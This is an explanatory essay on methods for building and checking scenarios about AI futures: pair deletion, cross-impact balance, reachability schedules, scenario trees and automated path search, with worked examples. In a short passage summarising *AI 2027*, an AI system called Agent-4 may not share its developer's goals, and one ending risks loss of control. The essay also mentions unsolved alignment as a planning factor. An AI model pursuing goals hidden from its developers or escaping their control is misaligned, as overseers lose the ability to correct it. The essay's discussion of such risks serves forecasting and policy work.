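For its 2025 scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and kept nine, choosing them to be as causally independent as possible. The factors it dropped included some that mainly drive others, such as a public backlash, and some that mainly follow from others, such as job losses.

Each of the nine is a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research and development (R&D) at least threefold. Another is whether the US and Chinese governments have both launched large projects to outpace each other, and a third is whether countries have signed a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models.

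The nine parameters are not fully independent, even by CFG's own account. It notes that powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, make it harder for one developer to get far ahead, and whether one developer is far ahead is another of the nine parameters. The team therefore needed a consistency check. Nine yes-or-no parameters make 512 combinations, and the team worked through pairs and triplets and discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It describes four discards:

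| Discarded combination | Reason given | Kind of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| No automated AI R&D and no reliable way to align advanced systems with their developers' goals | less capable systems make misalignment less dangerous | relevance |
| A developer a year ahead of all others, a narrow US lead over China, and no international agreement | both leads can't exist unless countries coordinate | consistency |
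| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | futures with misuse matter more for policy | relevance |
| An escalating US–China race without automated AI R&D | AI would probably not become a security priority | causal plausibility |

Only the second is a claim that levels contradict one another. CFG says it dropped the third "not because it is unlikely", which readers need to know. The fourth is disputable, because governments might start racing when they expect automated R&D, some years before anyone achieves it.

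If applied literally, the first discard deletes every future in which AI R&D has not been automated and alignment remains unsolved, but oddly keeps those in which progress is slow and alignment has been solved. The team presumably meant to stop tracking alignment in slow futures, which would merge the two groups of cells instead of deleting one.

Two of the published entries also contain errors that would matter to anyone who repeated the exercise. The code for the third discard specifies weak guardrails against misuse, so it describes the futures that the team wanted to keep. The parameter list defines a narrow US lead as less than a year, but the explanation of the second discard says at least a year. If the lead is at least a year, there is no conflict, because one American company could be a year ahead of everybody. If it is less than a year, no American developer could be that far ahead,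 but a Chinese developer could be, without any international agreement. If "less than a year ahead" includes being behind, the discard removes a future that governments would want to know about. Readers can see these errors because the team published its reasons, and a study that reports only the combinations it kept could contain similar ones.

Together, the four discards leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The team then grouped these by similarity into about ten stories, so the final set depends heavily on judgements about which differences matter. CFG's *The future of AI* presents the result as five core scenarios with two endings each. It describes them with just two variables, the pace of progress (fast or gradual) and whether development is centralised or decentralised.

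Twenty outside experts reviewed the drafts. CFG's team had assumed that an arms race between the US and China would lead to acute conflict, but some reviewers suggested that the rivals might act more cautiously and remain divided for a long time, so the team wrote an ending for each possibility. The consistency check could not have found this gap, because none of the nine parameters distinguishes a war from a long stand-off.

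## Scoring how the axes act on one another: cross-impact balance

When analysts delete inconsistent pairs, they judge only whether two levels can occur together. They have no way to record that an enforced cap would slow compute growth a great deal, while slow growth would do little to bring about a cap. In cross-impact balance, experts score each influence separately in each direction, and a calculation then finds the cells in which every level has the support of the others. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, dates his method to 2001 and its first full description to 2006. Critics of earlier cross-impact methods had objected to running complex calculations on expert judgements. His version needs only addition and comparison:

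1. For each level of each axis, experts judge how strongly it promotes or hinders every level of the other axes. The scores usually run from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes), with 0 for no influence.
2. The analyst picks a cell and looks only at the scores that come from its chosen levels.
3. For every level on every axis, chosen or not, the analyst adds up the scores it receives.
4. The cell is consistent if, on every axis, the chosen level has a total at least as high as its rivals. Ties count as consistent.

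In symbols, let zᵢ be the chosen level on axis i, and let Cᵢⱼ(k, l) be the score for the influence of level k on axis i on level l of axis j. A cell is consistent if, for every axis j and every level l on that axis,

Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

where the sum runs over all the axes other than j.

Experts score only direct influences. If a cap lowers capability only by limiting compute, its score for capability is 0, because the calculation already counts that effect through the compute axis. Weimer-Jehle illustrates this with five people who each agree with a statement, disagree with it or don't care, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Only two are consistent, and in both, Tom and Ray have the same opinion. Neither listens to the other, but Ray influences Helen, who influences Tom.

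### Eight cells

Cutting the 27-cell example to two levels per axis makes it small enough to calculate by hand. The scores below are invented. Each row shows how a level affects the levels in the columns.

| Influence of | Slow growth | Fast growth | No limit | Cap | Modest | Above experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow compute growth | – | – | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Fast compute growth | – | – | −1 | +1 | −2 | +2 |
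| No binding limit | −1 | +1 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Enforced cap | +3 | −3 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Modest capability | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 | – | – |
| Capability above experts | −2 | +2 | +2 | −2 | – | – |

Investors put more money into compute when systems impress them and less when systems disappoint. Fast growth in compute slightly favours a cap, since new data centres strain electricity supplies and provoke opposition. Both capability levels favour no cap, because governments see little need to restrain modest systems and fear falling behind their rivals if systems surpass the experts.

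The scores for the two levels of an axis add up to zero. Weimer-Jehle recommends this because whatever promotes one level should hinder the others. With only two levels, their totals are then equal and opposite, so a cell is consistent if none of its three chosen levels has a negative total.

In the cell with fast growth, no limit and capability above the experts, fast growth receives +1 from the absence of a limit and +2 from capability, a total of +3. "No limit" receives −1 from fast growth and +2 from capability, a total of +1. "Above experts" receives +2 from fast growth and nothing from policy, a total of +2. All three totals are positive, so the cell is consistent.

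| Compute growth | Policy | Capability | Compute total | Policy total | Capability total | Largest gap to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | no limit | modest | +1 | +2 | +2 | **none: consistent** |
| Slow | no limit | above experts | −3 | +2 | −2 | 6 |
| Slow | cap | modest | +5 | −2 | +2 | 4 |
| Slow | cap | above experts | +1 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| Fast | no limit | modest | −1 | +1 | −2 | 4 |
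| Fast | no limit | above experts | +3 | +1 | +2 | **none: consistent** |
| Fast | cap | modest | −5 | −1 | −2 | 10 |
| Fast | cap | above experts | −1 | −1 | +2 | 2 |

Two cells remain, a boom and a lull. In the boom, capable systems bring in the money for compute that makes them more capable. In the lull, weak systems attract little money and stay weak. Neither cell includes a cap, because the scores in the table don't support one strongly enough.

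The last column is Weimer-Jehle's measure of inconsistency, the largest amount by which another level outscores the chosen one on any axis. The inconsistent combination closest to being consistent is fast growth, a cap and capability above the experts. If the cap hindered fast growth by 2 points instead of 3, and capability above the experts hindered a cap by 1 point instead of 2, this combination would tie on both axes and count as consistent. Readers can't see how close it is if an analyst reports only the consistent combinations.

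### One changed score

The least certain judgement in the score table is that capability above the experts favours having no limit. Governments might race or become alarmed, and the events of 2026 don't settle how most would react. Suppose the panel can't agree and replaces the +2 and −2 with zeros.

In the boom, the total for "no limit" falls from +1 to −1, because the only remaining influence on policy is the mild opposition to data centres, which favours a cap. The boom is now inconsistent, and the lull is the only consistent scenario left. Just by admitting its ignorance, the panel has ruled out the future that many AI planners worry about most. If it had instead lowered the scores to +1 and −1, the policy axis would have tied and the boom would have remained consistent.

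Suppose the cap is also set so high that it doesn't slow compute growth, and the panel changes the scores for the cap's effects on compute to 0. The cell with fast growth, a cap and capability above the experts becomes consistent, with totals of +2, +1 and +2. In this example, a cap can be part of a consistent scenario only if it doesn't slow compute growth. A cap that does slow growth makes systems less capable, and in this score table less capable systems give governments no reason to keep the cap.

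Weimer-Jehle proves that multiplying all the influences on one axis by the same positive number doesn't change which cells are consistent. An expert who tends to give large scores therefore doesn't distort the result if they score every influence on capability. But if one expert scores the influence of compute on capability and another scores the influence of policy on it, the expert who gives larger scores gets more weight. Studies that divide the scoring among experts should therefore have one expert score all the influences on a given axis.

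### How scoring differs from deleting pairs

An analyst using pair deletion on the same eight cells might rule out two pairs, fast growth with a cap and slow growth with capability above the experts. That would leave the boom, the lull and two cells that fail cross-impact balance. One combines slow growth, a cap and modest capability. It contains no contradiction, and a government might well keep a cap on weak systems out of caution or habit. The other combines fast growth, no cap and modest capability. It fails because the scores are based on the assumption that compute strongly drives capability, which paradigm shift advocates dispute.

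Scoring takes twice as many judgements, 24 instead of 12 in this example, because a cap's effect on growth and growth's effect on a cap are separate entries, but it lets weak influences add up. In a study with more axes, fast compute growth might give capability above the experts +2, while scarce data, slow progress in algorithms and a shortage of researchers each give it −1. The total is −1, so the cell fails. An analyst judging pairs would have kept the cell, because none of the three obstacles rules out that level of capability on its own.

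Because cross-impact balance adds up the scores, positive scores from other axes can outweigh a −3 even when two levels truly contradict each other. Deleting the contradictory pairs before scoring the rest is therefore safer.

Scoring can also catch some conflicts among three levels. For example, the three blocs cannot each hold at least 40 per cent of the world's AI compute. Suppose each bloc with at least 40 per cent adds −1 to the score for another bloc having that much, each bloc with less adds +1, and the scores for a smaller share are the reverse. If all three blocs have at least 40 per cent, each one's level totals −2, so the impossible cell fails. But the cell in which no bloc has 40 per cent also fails, even though compute could be split evenly three ways, because each bloc then receives +2 towards a larger share.

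Adding scores also can't represent an influence whose direction depends on another axis. Letting anyone download AI models may improve safety while the models are weak, because more people can find their faults. It may reduce safety once the models are strong enough to help build weapons. But the score for how open access affects safety has the same sign at every level of capability. Weimer-Jehle proves that his method can represent any system with a finite number of states, though complex relationships may need extra axes. Here, one axis could combine access and capability.

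A cell is therefore "consistent" only in the sense that its outcomes support one another, given the scores. It may still be unlikely, and the method can label a cell inconsistent even though it is possible. *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency* (Song, Zhang and Lu, 2025) treats consistency as separate from feasibility and likelihood, and notes that a consistent scenario may be politically difficult. It recommends the method for screening assumptions before running an energy model, though the results depend on subjective choices of factors and scores.

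Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2022) argue in *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that cross-impact methods without probabilities are a problem in risk assessment, where an estimate may be too high but should not be too low. In the eight-cell example, if a dangerous cell is inconsistent but has a 5 per cent chance of occurring, deleting it removes that risk from the assessment.

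### Combinations the world passes through

An unstable combination can matter a great deal if the world passes through it. After the panel changed its score, the boom combination was unstable because it lacked the cap that the other levels favoured. But a legislature might take years to pass a cap, and until then people would live with fast growth, capability above the experts and no cap. The scores contain no dates, so they can't show whether the combination would last a month or the full four years.

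Weimer-Jehle describes a procedure called succession, which is better understood as a way to search for consistent cells than as a history of such changes. The analyst replaces every unsupported level with the best-supported one, recalculates the totals and repeats. In the boom with the changed score, the government first imposes a cap. Compute growth then slows, capability becomes modest and the government lifts the cap, which leaves the lull. This sequence would be absurd as a history, because developers wouldn't forget how to build systems they already had. Weimer-Jehle gives four versions of the replacement rule, which all lead to the same consistent cells but may go through different intermediate ones.

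Some systems never settle into a consistent scenario. Suppose frequent accidents lead to strict rules, strict rules make accidents rare, governments then relax the rules, and loose rules make accidents frequent again. None of the four combinations of accidents and rules is consistent, because each one causes either the accident rate or the rules to change. A study that kept only consistent scenarios would report none of them, although all four would keep recurring. Weimer-Jehle calls this a cycle, and analysts can report it alongside any consistent scenarios.

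The present may also be unstable. In the German energy study described below, the starting year, 2025, is not in equilibrium, so a planner who kept only stable combinations would have excluded the actual conditions of that year.

This is a strong reason for AI planners not to use consistency as the only test. Plans may matter most after systems become very capable but before governments respond. A study could publish both the stable cells, where the world might settle, and the unstable cells the world is likely to pass through on the way.

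### The older climate storylines

Before the matrix of societies and warming, climate researchers used scenarios from the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* by the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science. The IPCC based these scenarios on four storylines about how the world might develop, and intended the storylines to keep the driving forces in each scenario consistent with one another. Combining rapid technological change with low labour productivity and stagnant incomes, for example, would be inconsistent.

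Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, tested that claim with cross-impact balance. They scored the four storylines for consistency and compared them with a very large number of other combinations of the same factors. The storylines varied widely in consistency, even though careful writers had tried to make every one consistent.

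Schweizer and Kriegler also found that the set underrepresented highly carbon-intensive development. One of the three variants of the IPCC's A1 storyline relied heavily on fossil fuels, but the calculation suggested that such futures deserved more attention. Pair deletion would not have shown this, because it doesn't rank the remaining cells. A high ranking doesn't mean that a future is likely, and other experts might have scored the influences differently.

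Researchers later applied the method to the factors behind the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, the five accounts of society in the newer climate matrix. They used judgements from 19 experts to rank about 1.5 million combinations of 13 factors, then analysed the 1,000 most consistent. Keeping many high-ranking combinations makes one doubtful score less likely to remove an important future.

### Eleven stable futures out of four million

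The Cascade Institute used cross-impact balance to study the "polycrisis", its term for crises in several global systems that feed one another. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) describes the world in 2040 with 11 factors, such as energy, food, conflict and type of government. Each factor has three to five levels, 45 in all, which make 4.05 million combinations. The team filled in more than 1,800 scores after 18 months of preliminary work. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* lists published research, consultation with experts and experienced estimation as possible sources of such scores.

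Only 11 of the combinations are consistent, about one in 368,000. The team sorts them into three groups:

- **Illiberal Decline:** Nine similar scenarios describe poverty, inequality, authoritarian government and violence.
- **Mad Max:** One scenario describes social, economic and environmental collapse.
- **Hope:** One scenario has strong democracy, guided economic growth, relative equality and a falling impact on the environment.

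The team ran succession from every inconsistent combination. More than three million ended in Illiberal Decline, about half a million in Mad Max and about ten thousand in Hope. The method doesn't support Homer-Dixon and colleagues' description of the stable scenarios as the world's "most probable futures". The counts give all 4.05 million starting points equal weight, while the real world starts from only one. The counts also change if the team divides a factor into more levels, and Weimer-Jehle notes that they can depend on which replacement rule an analyst uses. The finding that Hope can sustain itself is more useful, although it doesn't show that the world can reach Hope from where it is today.

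Four of the five scenarios that attract the most combinations have a consistency value of 0, which means that on at least one factor another level has equal support. These four form two pairs. The scenarios in each pair differ only in whether warming by 2100 is between 2.5 and 4°C or above 4°C, so the scores must support both amounts of warming equally. A one-point change in a relevant score could eliminate one scenario in a pair.

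Homer-Dixon and colleagues also use higher scores to mean greater confidence that an influence exists, whereas Weimer-Jehle uses them to mean a stronger influence. Three slight but well-documented influences can therefore outweigh a very strong one that the team is unsure about. A zero can mean that there is little or no influence, that opposing influences cancel out, or that the team was too uncertain to judge. As the eight-cell example showed, entering a zero for uncertainty can eliminate a scenario.

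Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that their values and perceptions influence the scores. They expect errors to be generally unbiased and so to cancel out. They also plan to publish the matrix with a justification for every score, so that others can enter their own. Having others rescore the matrix would be a better test than relying on errors to cancel, especially for results that depend on a tie.

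### A simulated panel of experts

Scoring by hand is slow, so some researchers have tried using a language model instead. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, had one model play all five members of a panel on Germany's energy transition to 2050, with experts in policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. The simulated experts chose 15 factors with three levels each, which make about 14 million combinations and require 1,890 scores. Ross and Ross instructed them to challenge one another and not to agree too quickly, but required a consensus on every item. The paper had not been peer-reviewed when it appeared in April 2026.

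Ross and Ross say the process takes days rather than months. They also keep the full transcripts, more than 250,000 words, so a critic can look up the stated reason for a score. Human workshops rarely leave such a record. But all five experts are the same model, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people with separate training and experience. Ross and Ross mention the possibility of using a different model for each expert, but this would help only to the extent that the models make different errors.

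Human panels could also copy the study's way of handling uncertainty. The simulated experts rated their confidence in each score from 1 to 5. The program then ran the calculation 10,000 times with randomly altered scores, changing the less certain ones more. In the eight-cell example, if independent random errors with a standard deviation of one point were added to the original scores, the boom would remain consistent in about 69 per cent of runs and the lull in about 65 per cent. The near miss with fast growth, a cap and capability above the experts would be consistent in about 5 per cent. These percentages measure how much the result depends on the exact scores, not how likely each future is.

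The program also produced sequences of scenarios at five-year intervals. Ten simulated stakeholders compared four of these sequences and chose one. They were instructed to prefer sequences that reached net-zero emissions by 2050, so their choice of a net-zero future is not evidence that such a future is likely.

Ross and Ross warn that consistent scores do not guarantee a coherent story. In their chosen sequence, policy tightens in 2045 and public acceptance falls in the final period. The model produced that fall by a random draw unrelated to the policy change, but a writer might wrongly explain it as a public reaction against stricter policy. One passage of the paper also describes a decisive shift in 2035, while another has emissions flat through 2040. Someone has to check the finished story for such problems.

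The program includes two fixes that other studies could use. It can forbid particular pairs, so that support from elsewhere can't outweigh a contradiction. It can also strengthen an influence when two conditions occur together, so that, for example, fast permitting does more to expand the electricity grid if public acceptance is also high.

### AI as the subject

None of these applications is about the future of AI. The *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* at ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart group where the method originated, lists energy, climate and sustainability research as typical fields but says the method suits any subject. The Cascade Institute's model comes closest, with an information technology factor whose levels are limited, managed and unmanaged rollout. The rollout is unmanaged in all four tied scenarios and limited in Mad Max. With only these levels, the model can't distinguish a world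 with modest AI from one in which AI surpasses the experts.

An AI study could start from the links that GO-Science's workshop experts noted between the axes of the UK's 2023 scenarios. Those links conflict if an analyst treats them as bans on combinations, but if they were scored, they could be weighed against each other. The experts would first have to split each link into a separate influence in each direction and score each influence. For example, they would have to decide whether to give regulation's tendency to lag behind capability a 1 or a 3.

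## Whether a combination can be reached in time

A country with no licensing system today cannot have an enforced cap on compute next month, even if the cap is consistent with every other level in its cell. Pair deletion and cross-impact balance could both keep such a cell, because they compare levels with one another and ignore the date and the starting point.

A cell is reachable if at least one sequence of events leads to it from today's situation by the stated date, and each event is possible when it happens. Reachability depends on where the world starts, which events can follow which, and how long they take, so a cell that is unreachable by 2030 may be reachable by 2035. An analyst can show that a cell is reachable by describing one believable path, but has to rule out every path to show that it is unreachable.

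### A schedule for one cell

One cell combines threefold growth, an enforced cap and AI as capable as most people. In this example, the cap is 100 times the compute of today's largest training run and has to cover both the United States and China, because neither would accept it alone. Several things must happen within the four years to reach this cell. The durations below are invented.

| Step | What it has to wait for | Months |
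|---|---|---|
| Both governments decide to seek a cap | nothing | 6 |
| They negotiate an agreement and pass it into law | the decision | 12 |
| Engineers develop ways to verify how much compute a training run uses | nothing | 24 |
| Inspectors are hired, trained and given access to data centres | the law and the verification tools | 12 |
| Inspectors complete a first round of checks and penalties | the inspectors | 6 |

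Done one after another, these steps take 60 months, a year too long. If work on verification starts today, it runs alongside the politics and the cap is in force after 42 months (24 + 12 + 6). The cell is reachable only if the verification work starts within the next six months.

The schedule also limits what can trigger the cap. If AI systems equal most people in month 24, and the politics and the verification work begin only then, the cap arrives in month 66. To reach the cell in time, governments would have to act on a forecast or on an accident involving weaker systems.

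If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it passes the cell's 81-fold total in month 33, nine months before the cap is in force. The cell therefore also requires something other than the cap, such as a shortage of chips, to slow growth first. A scenario writer who read only the three levels would probably attribute the slowdown to the cap.

### Linking the surviving cells into a tree

After pair deletion, an analyst using Rhyne's Field Anomaly Relaxation arranges the surviving cells in a tree whose branches are transitions from one cell to another. R. G. Coyle has been the method's main user apart from Rhyne, and later analysts have followed Coyle's advice on building the tree.

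In *A Practitioner's Experience of Using Field Anomaly Relaxation (FAR) to Craft Futures*, Duczynski describes applying FAR for Australia's special operations headquarters. A focus group started with more than 60 drivers of change that the organisation could not influence and merged them into seven axes, such as political will, regional stability and technology. The axes produced 14,400 cells, and pair deletion left 403. That was still too many for a tree, so the group combined similar cells into 46 clusters. It wrote each cluster on a sticky note and moved the notes around a wall until nobody had more to say about which transitions could work.

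In one transition, the state of the environment falls to its worst level and Australia's economy weakens relative to the region. The suggested cause is continued forest burning in Malaysia and Indonesia. A transition needs a cause like this, and a group that cannot think of one has reason to doubt the branch.

The tree has no dates, so it shows the order of events but cannot show whether they fit within a deadline. The group wrote 20 dated stories from it, including one in which an Ebola outbreak spreads from refugee camps to several continents during 2003. But Duczynski treats the details of such stories as interchangeable, and the dates don't come from any estimate of how long a transition takes. Clustering also means that a path may enter a cluster at one cell and leave from another, and nobody has checked that the world can get from the first to the second.

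Deleting pairs before building the tree can also remove possible paths. In the 27-cell example, an analyst might start from fivefold growth, no binding limit and modest capability, and aim for the cell with the 42-month schedule. Growth has to slow by one level, capability has to rise by one, and policy might move twice, first to licensing and then to a cap. These four moves can happen in 12 orders. Ruling out fivefold growth under an enforced cap leaves eight, because growth must then slow before the cap arrives. But the two conflict only as a four-year outcome. With a cap at 100 times today's largest run, fivefold growth can continue for about 34 months before it reaches the limit. An analyst who wants a tree should therefore ask whether each pair could hold for a while, which may give a different answer from asking whether it could be the end result.

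### Splitting at named events

Writers can also build a tree forwards from the present, without a grid. They name an event that could go more than one way and continue the story separately for each outcome.

In 2025, Zershaaneh Qureshi applied this approach to routes towards transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines* covers the debates over whether more compute will keep producing rapid progress and whether AI systems will speed up their own improvement. Qureshi draws seven scenarios of rapid progress from these debates and argues that TAI could plausibly arrive by 2035. The scenarios don't show planners what the world would look like if TAI came late.

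A tree can be smaller than a grid when one answer makes another question irrelevant. Suppose the first question is whether governments agree on a compute cap and the second is whether inspectors can enforce it. A grid has four cells, including one in which inspectors enforce a cap that doesn't exist. In a tree, the second question appears only on the "yes" branch, so there are three endings and the impossible combination is left out.

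A scenario tree can miss important events because it splits only at those somebody has named. In *Computational Scenario-based Capability Planning*, Abbass, Bender and colleagues (2009) distinguish branching points, which planners understand well enough to assign probabilities, from shocks such as the collapse of the Soviet Union. They were criticising probabilistic planning, but a scenario tree can leave out such shocks too. A grid partly avoids this problem because it includes combinations that nobody has yet explained.

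### Writing one storyline in full

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, is more detailed and covers far fewer futures. It tells a single story, from the early AI agents of 2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027, with two endings. By 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is using a system called Agent-4 to do AI research 50 times faster, without knowing whether Agent-4 shares its goals. A Chinese rival is two months behind. The endings depend on whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 and risks losing control, or stops and risks losing its lead.

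In a storyline, each step has to follow from the last, so a gap is easier to see than in a list of levels. The writers also paid outsiders to look for gaps. They offered $100 for an error, at least $250 for changing their minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. (A model of AI timelines supplied some of the dates.)

The group's next project, a scenario about what the US government should do, provides the clearest evidence that this kind of writing can expose an unreachable future. According to the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the writers wanted the United States and China to agree to pause development before either had an AI system that could outperform the best human programmers. They then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. So they added a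 crash programme, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story. This also changed their own policy priorities.

An analyst judging pairs would probably have judged "pause" and "before superhuman programmers" compatible, because they don't conflict. The problem was a missing step between today and the pause. But adding a programme to a story doesn't show that it would finish in time, and the post gives no estimate of how long it would take. In the invented schedule above, a delay of more than six months would have made the cap unachievable.

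The AI Futures Project calls the general practice "scenario scrutiny". Someone proposing a policy tries to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium". The world is in equilibrium when everyone has already taken the actions that best serve their interests, given what everyone else is doing. A treaty often fails this test at first, because countries that would otherwise be racing will probably look for ways to break out of it. In the schedule above, a path that includes the agreement must therefore also give both governments a reason to keep admitting inspectors after they sign.

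One reader objected that governments don't always pursue their national interest, and gave American tariffs as an example. The post partly addresses this by allowing for actors who fail to serve their own interests, as long as the writer explains why. It is harder to know what to conclude when nobody can write a story in which a proposal works. The AI Futures Project regards this as "a big red flag", which is reasonable if the proposal's supporters have tried hard, but the writers may still have missed a workable path.

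### Letting a program search for paths

A program can search for paths far more thoroughly than a group of writers. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) uses automated planning, a branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. *Polyscene* replaces the goal with a limit on the number of events, and the program returns one path to each outcome it can reach within that limit.

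Their worked example is a simplified version of Shell's scenario exercise in 1972. At the start, an oil cartel is united, the region is at peace and there is no embargo. Five events are possible:

- War breaks out.
- The oil-importing country resupplies its ally, but only during a war.
- The cartel imposes an embargo, but only after the resupply.
- The cartel splits.
- The importer's economy grows, but only once the cartel has split.

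The analyst also writes a consistency rule that an embargo requires a united cartel. Checking each event's conditions only when it happens doesn't enforce this rule. In the sequence "war, resupply, embargo, split", the cartel is united when it imposes the embargo and still united just before it splits, so every event is allowed, but the sequence ends with a divided cartel enforcing an embargo. Abdelwahed and colleagues therefore apply the rule to every state in a sequence, and the program rejects this sequence.

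The cartel may or may not be united, and there may or may not be a war, so there are four possible outcomes. With a limit of three events, the program finds two of the four outcomes.

| Cartel | Region | Result with at most three events |
|---|---|---|
| united | at war | reached: war, resupply, embargo |
| divided | at peace | reached: split, growth |
| divided | at war | out of reach |
| united | at peace | left out because it is what the organisation already expects |

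A divided cartel and a war are compatible. But the program also requires events to be connected, so a war has to lead to a resupply and a split has to lead to growth. That takes four events, and the outcome appears once the analyst raises the limit to four. The last row is instead missing because the program keeps only scenarios that challenge expectations and change something the organisation cares about. An outcome's absence from the set therefore doesn't prove that it is unreachable.

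For the cell with the compute cap, the equivalent rule would be that an enforced cap requires working verification. If developers learned in month 45 how to hide their training runs, the cap would no longer count as enforced in month 48, even though every earlier step had been possible.

### Wars and shipping routes

Abdelwahed and colleagues tried the program on conflicts among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The six countries form 15 pairs, which allow 32,768 (2¹⁵) combinations of war and peace. Starting from news data for the end of 2020 and allowing five events, the program reached eight of these combinations. Five pairs were each at war in at least one of the eight. By January 2026, three of those five pairs had fought (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten had.

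Picking five of the 15 pairs at random would have included all three wars about 2 per cent of the time. But the starting data already listed seven pairs as hostile or tense, and all three wars were among them. Picking five of those seven at random would have included all three wars 29 per cent of the time, so the search added fairly little. Abdelwahed and colleagues wrote the model after the wars had happened, and they present the comparison as an illustration, not as a standalone test.

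The misses are more informative about reachability. In June 2025, Russia was at war with Ukraine while Iran and the United States were exchanging strikes. The program could not reach that combination with five events, but it did with seven, when the number of outcomes rose from eight to 11. An analyst who had treated the five-event set as complete would have ruled out a combination that occurred.

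A second study used the program to examine how disruptions on shipping routes could affect a manufacturer's supply of parts. The Suez Canal set included the diversion of container ships away from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but not the stoppages at Tesla, Volvo and other European factories in January 2024. In the model, a factory stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock. Those six events exceed the limit of five. Abdelwahed and colleagues suggest that scenarios with a higher limit could reach a stoppage, but they counted the same three outcomes in the Suez set when they allowed seven events.

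Some of the paths also reached the right ending for the wrong reason. In the model, ships avoided the Panama Canal because of a blockage, when the real cause was drought. Ukraine also appealed to Iran for help before Russia attacked, although the model started with Iran hostile to Ukraine. A planner who used these paths to decide what to monitor would have looked for the wrong warning signs.

For AI, the larger difficulty is that the program counts events, not months. A late delivery counts as one event whether the delay lasts a day or a quarter. The method in principle allows an analyst to assign each event a number of months, but the program adds those months together. It would calculate 60 months for the compute cap and classify it as unreachable, because it could not account for verification work done during the negotiations. Testing a deadline requires a schedule that lets steps overlap.

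### Likelihood, detail and the number of paths

A storyline covers very little of what could happen. If each of ten steps has a 90 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a 35 per cent chance, and with 20 steps it has a 12 per cent chance. This is a serious objection to using one story as a forecast, but one path is enough to show that a combination can be reached in time. Relying on one path is a problem for policy, because a government might reach the same compute cap through patient negotiation or after a disaster and would need to prepare differently for each. The AI Futures Project accepts that policies should work in many plausible worlds and gives this as a reason for writing several scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points.

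Detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is. The AI Futures Project itself cites the simulation heuristic, the tendency to rate events as more likely when they are easy to imagine. *Rise of the futurists* (2020), from the US think tank Brookings, warns of anchoring, in which all later estimates are based on the first, and which is more likely when planners rely on a single scenario. Writers can also become overconfident, because a concrete story feels finished even where they skipped over something they didn't understand.

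The usual reply is that abstract arguments hide even more confusion, and the missing verification technology supports this. But the detail that exposed the gap would also make the finished story more persuasive. A study could keep the benefit and reduce the risk by publishing a plain list of steps beside the story, with a duration and confidence level for each. Readers could then dispute the 24 months for verification without arguing about the characters.

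The number of paths is the hardest limit to avoid. Five yes-or-no splits produce 32 endings, as many as a grid of five two-level axes, unless some splits matter only on certain branches. Counting the order of events increases the number further. Nine two-level axes have 512 cells, but nine changes can happen in 362,880 orders. Abdelwahed and colleagues return only one path for each outcome, but their program still searches all the orders of independent events. They leave the problem of skipping redundant orders to future work.

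A team that has already chosen four or five scenarios has a much smaller task, because it needs to find only one path to each. It can work backwards from the end state by asking what had to be in place just before. If it finds no path to a scenario, it can report which step took too long, since an earlier start or a later date might make the scenario reachable.

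## Calculating capability instead of choosing it

A team can choose only the causes, such as compute growth and policy, and use a model to calculate the resulting capability. The set then contains no combinations that the model can't produce, so none have to be removed later. A team that instead starts with a finished scenario and looks for a path to it may discover too late that no path exists. Some climate models, for example, could not reach a target of 1.9 W/m².

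The method still needs judgement about how causes lead to capability. Most models of AI progress link the two through effective compute, which includes gains in algorithmic efficiency as well as training compute.

### Effective compute over four years

If compute grows c times a year and algorithms become a times as efficient each year, then after four years

growth in effective compute = (c × a)⁴

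If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, effective compute grows 9⁴ = 6,561-fold in four years. It grows by the same amount if compute grows 1.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, because these rates also multiply to 9. By this measure, the two futures end with equally capable systems, although actual compute grows 81-fold in the first and about fivefold in the second.

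The 27-cell example can use this calculation if algorithmic progress becomes an axis and capability becomes a result. Suppose that matching most people takes 1,000 times today's effective compute and surpassing the experts takes 10,000 times. (Like the example's other values, these thresholds are invented.)

| Algorithmic gain | Compute 1.5 times a year | Compute 3 times a year | Compute 5 times a year |
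|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5: modest | 81: modest | 625: modest |
| 3 times a year | 410: modest | 6,561: most people | 50,625: above experts |
| 6 times a year | 6,561: most people | 104,976: above experts | 810,000: above experts |

Each of the nine pairs of causes leads to one capability level, so the other 18 cells of a full grid never arise.

No cell in the table combines the slowest compute growth with capability above the experts. That combination would require effective compute to grow tenfold a year, so algorithms would have to improve by a factor of about 6.7 a year. It is infeasible only if algorithms can't improve that fast. Instead of leaving the cell empty, a study could publish the required rate and let readers judge whether it is plausible. The two cells at 6,561 also narrowly miss the top level, since they would reach 10,000 about two months after the deadline.

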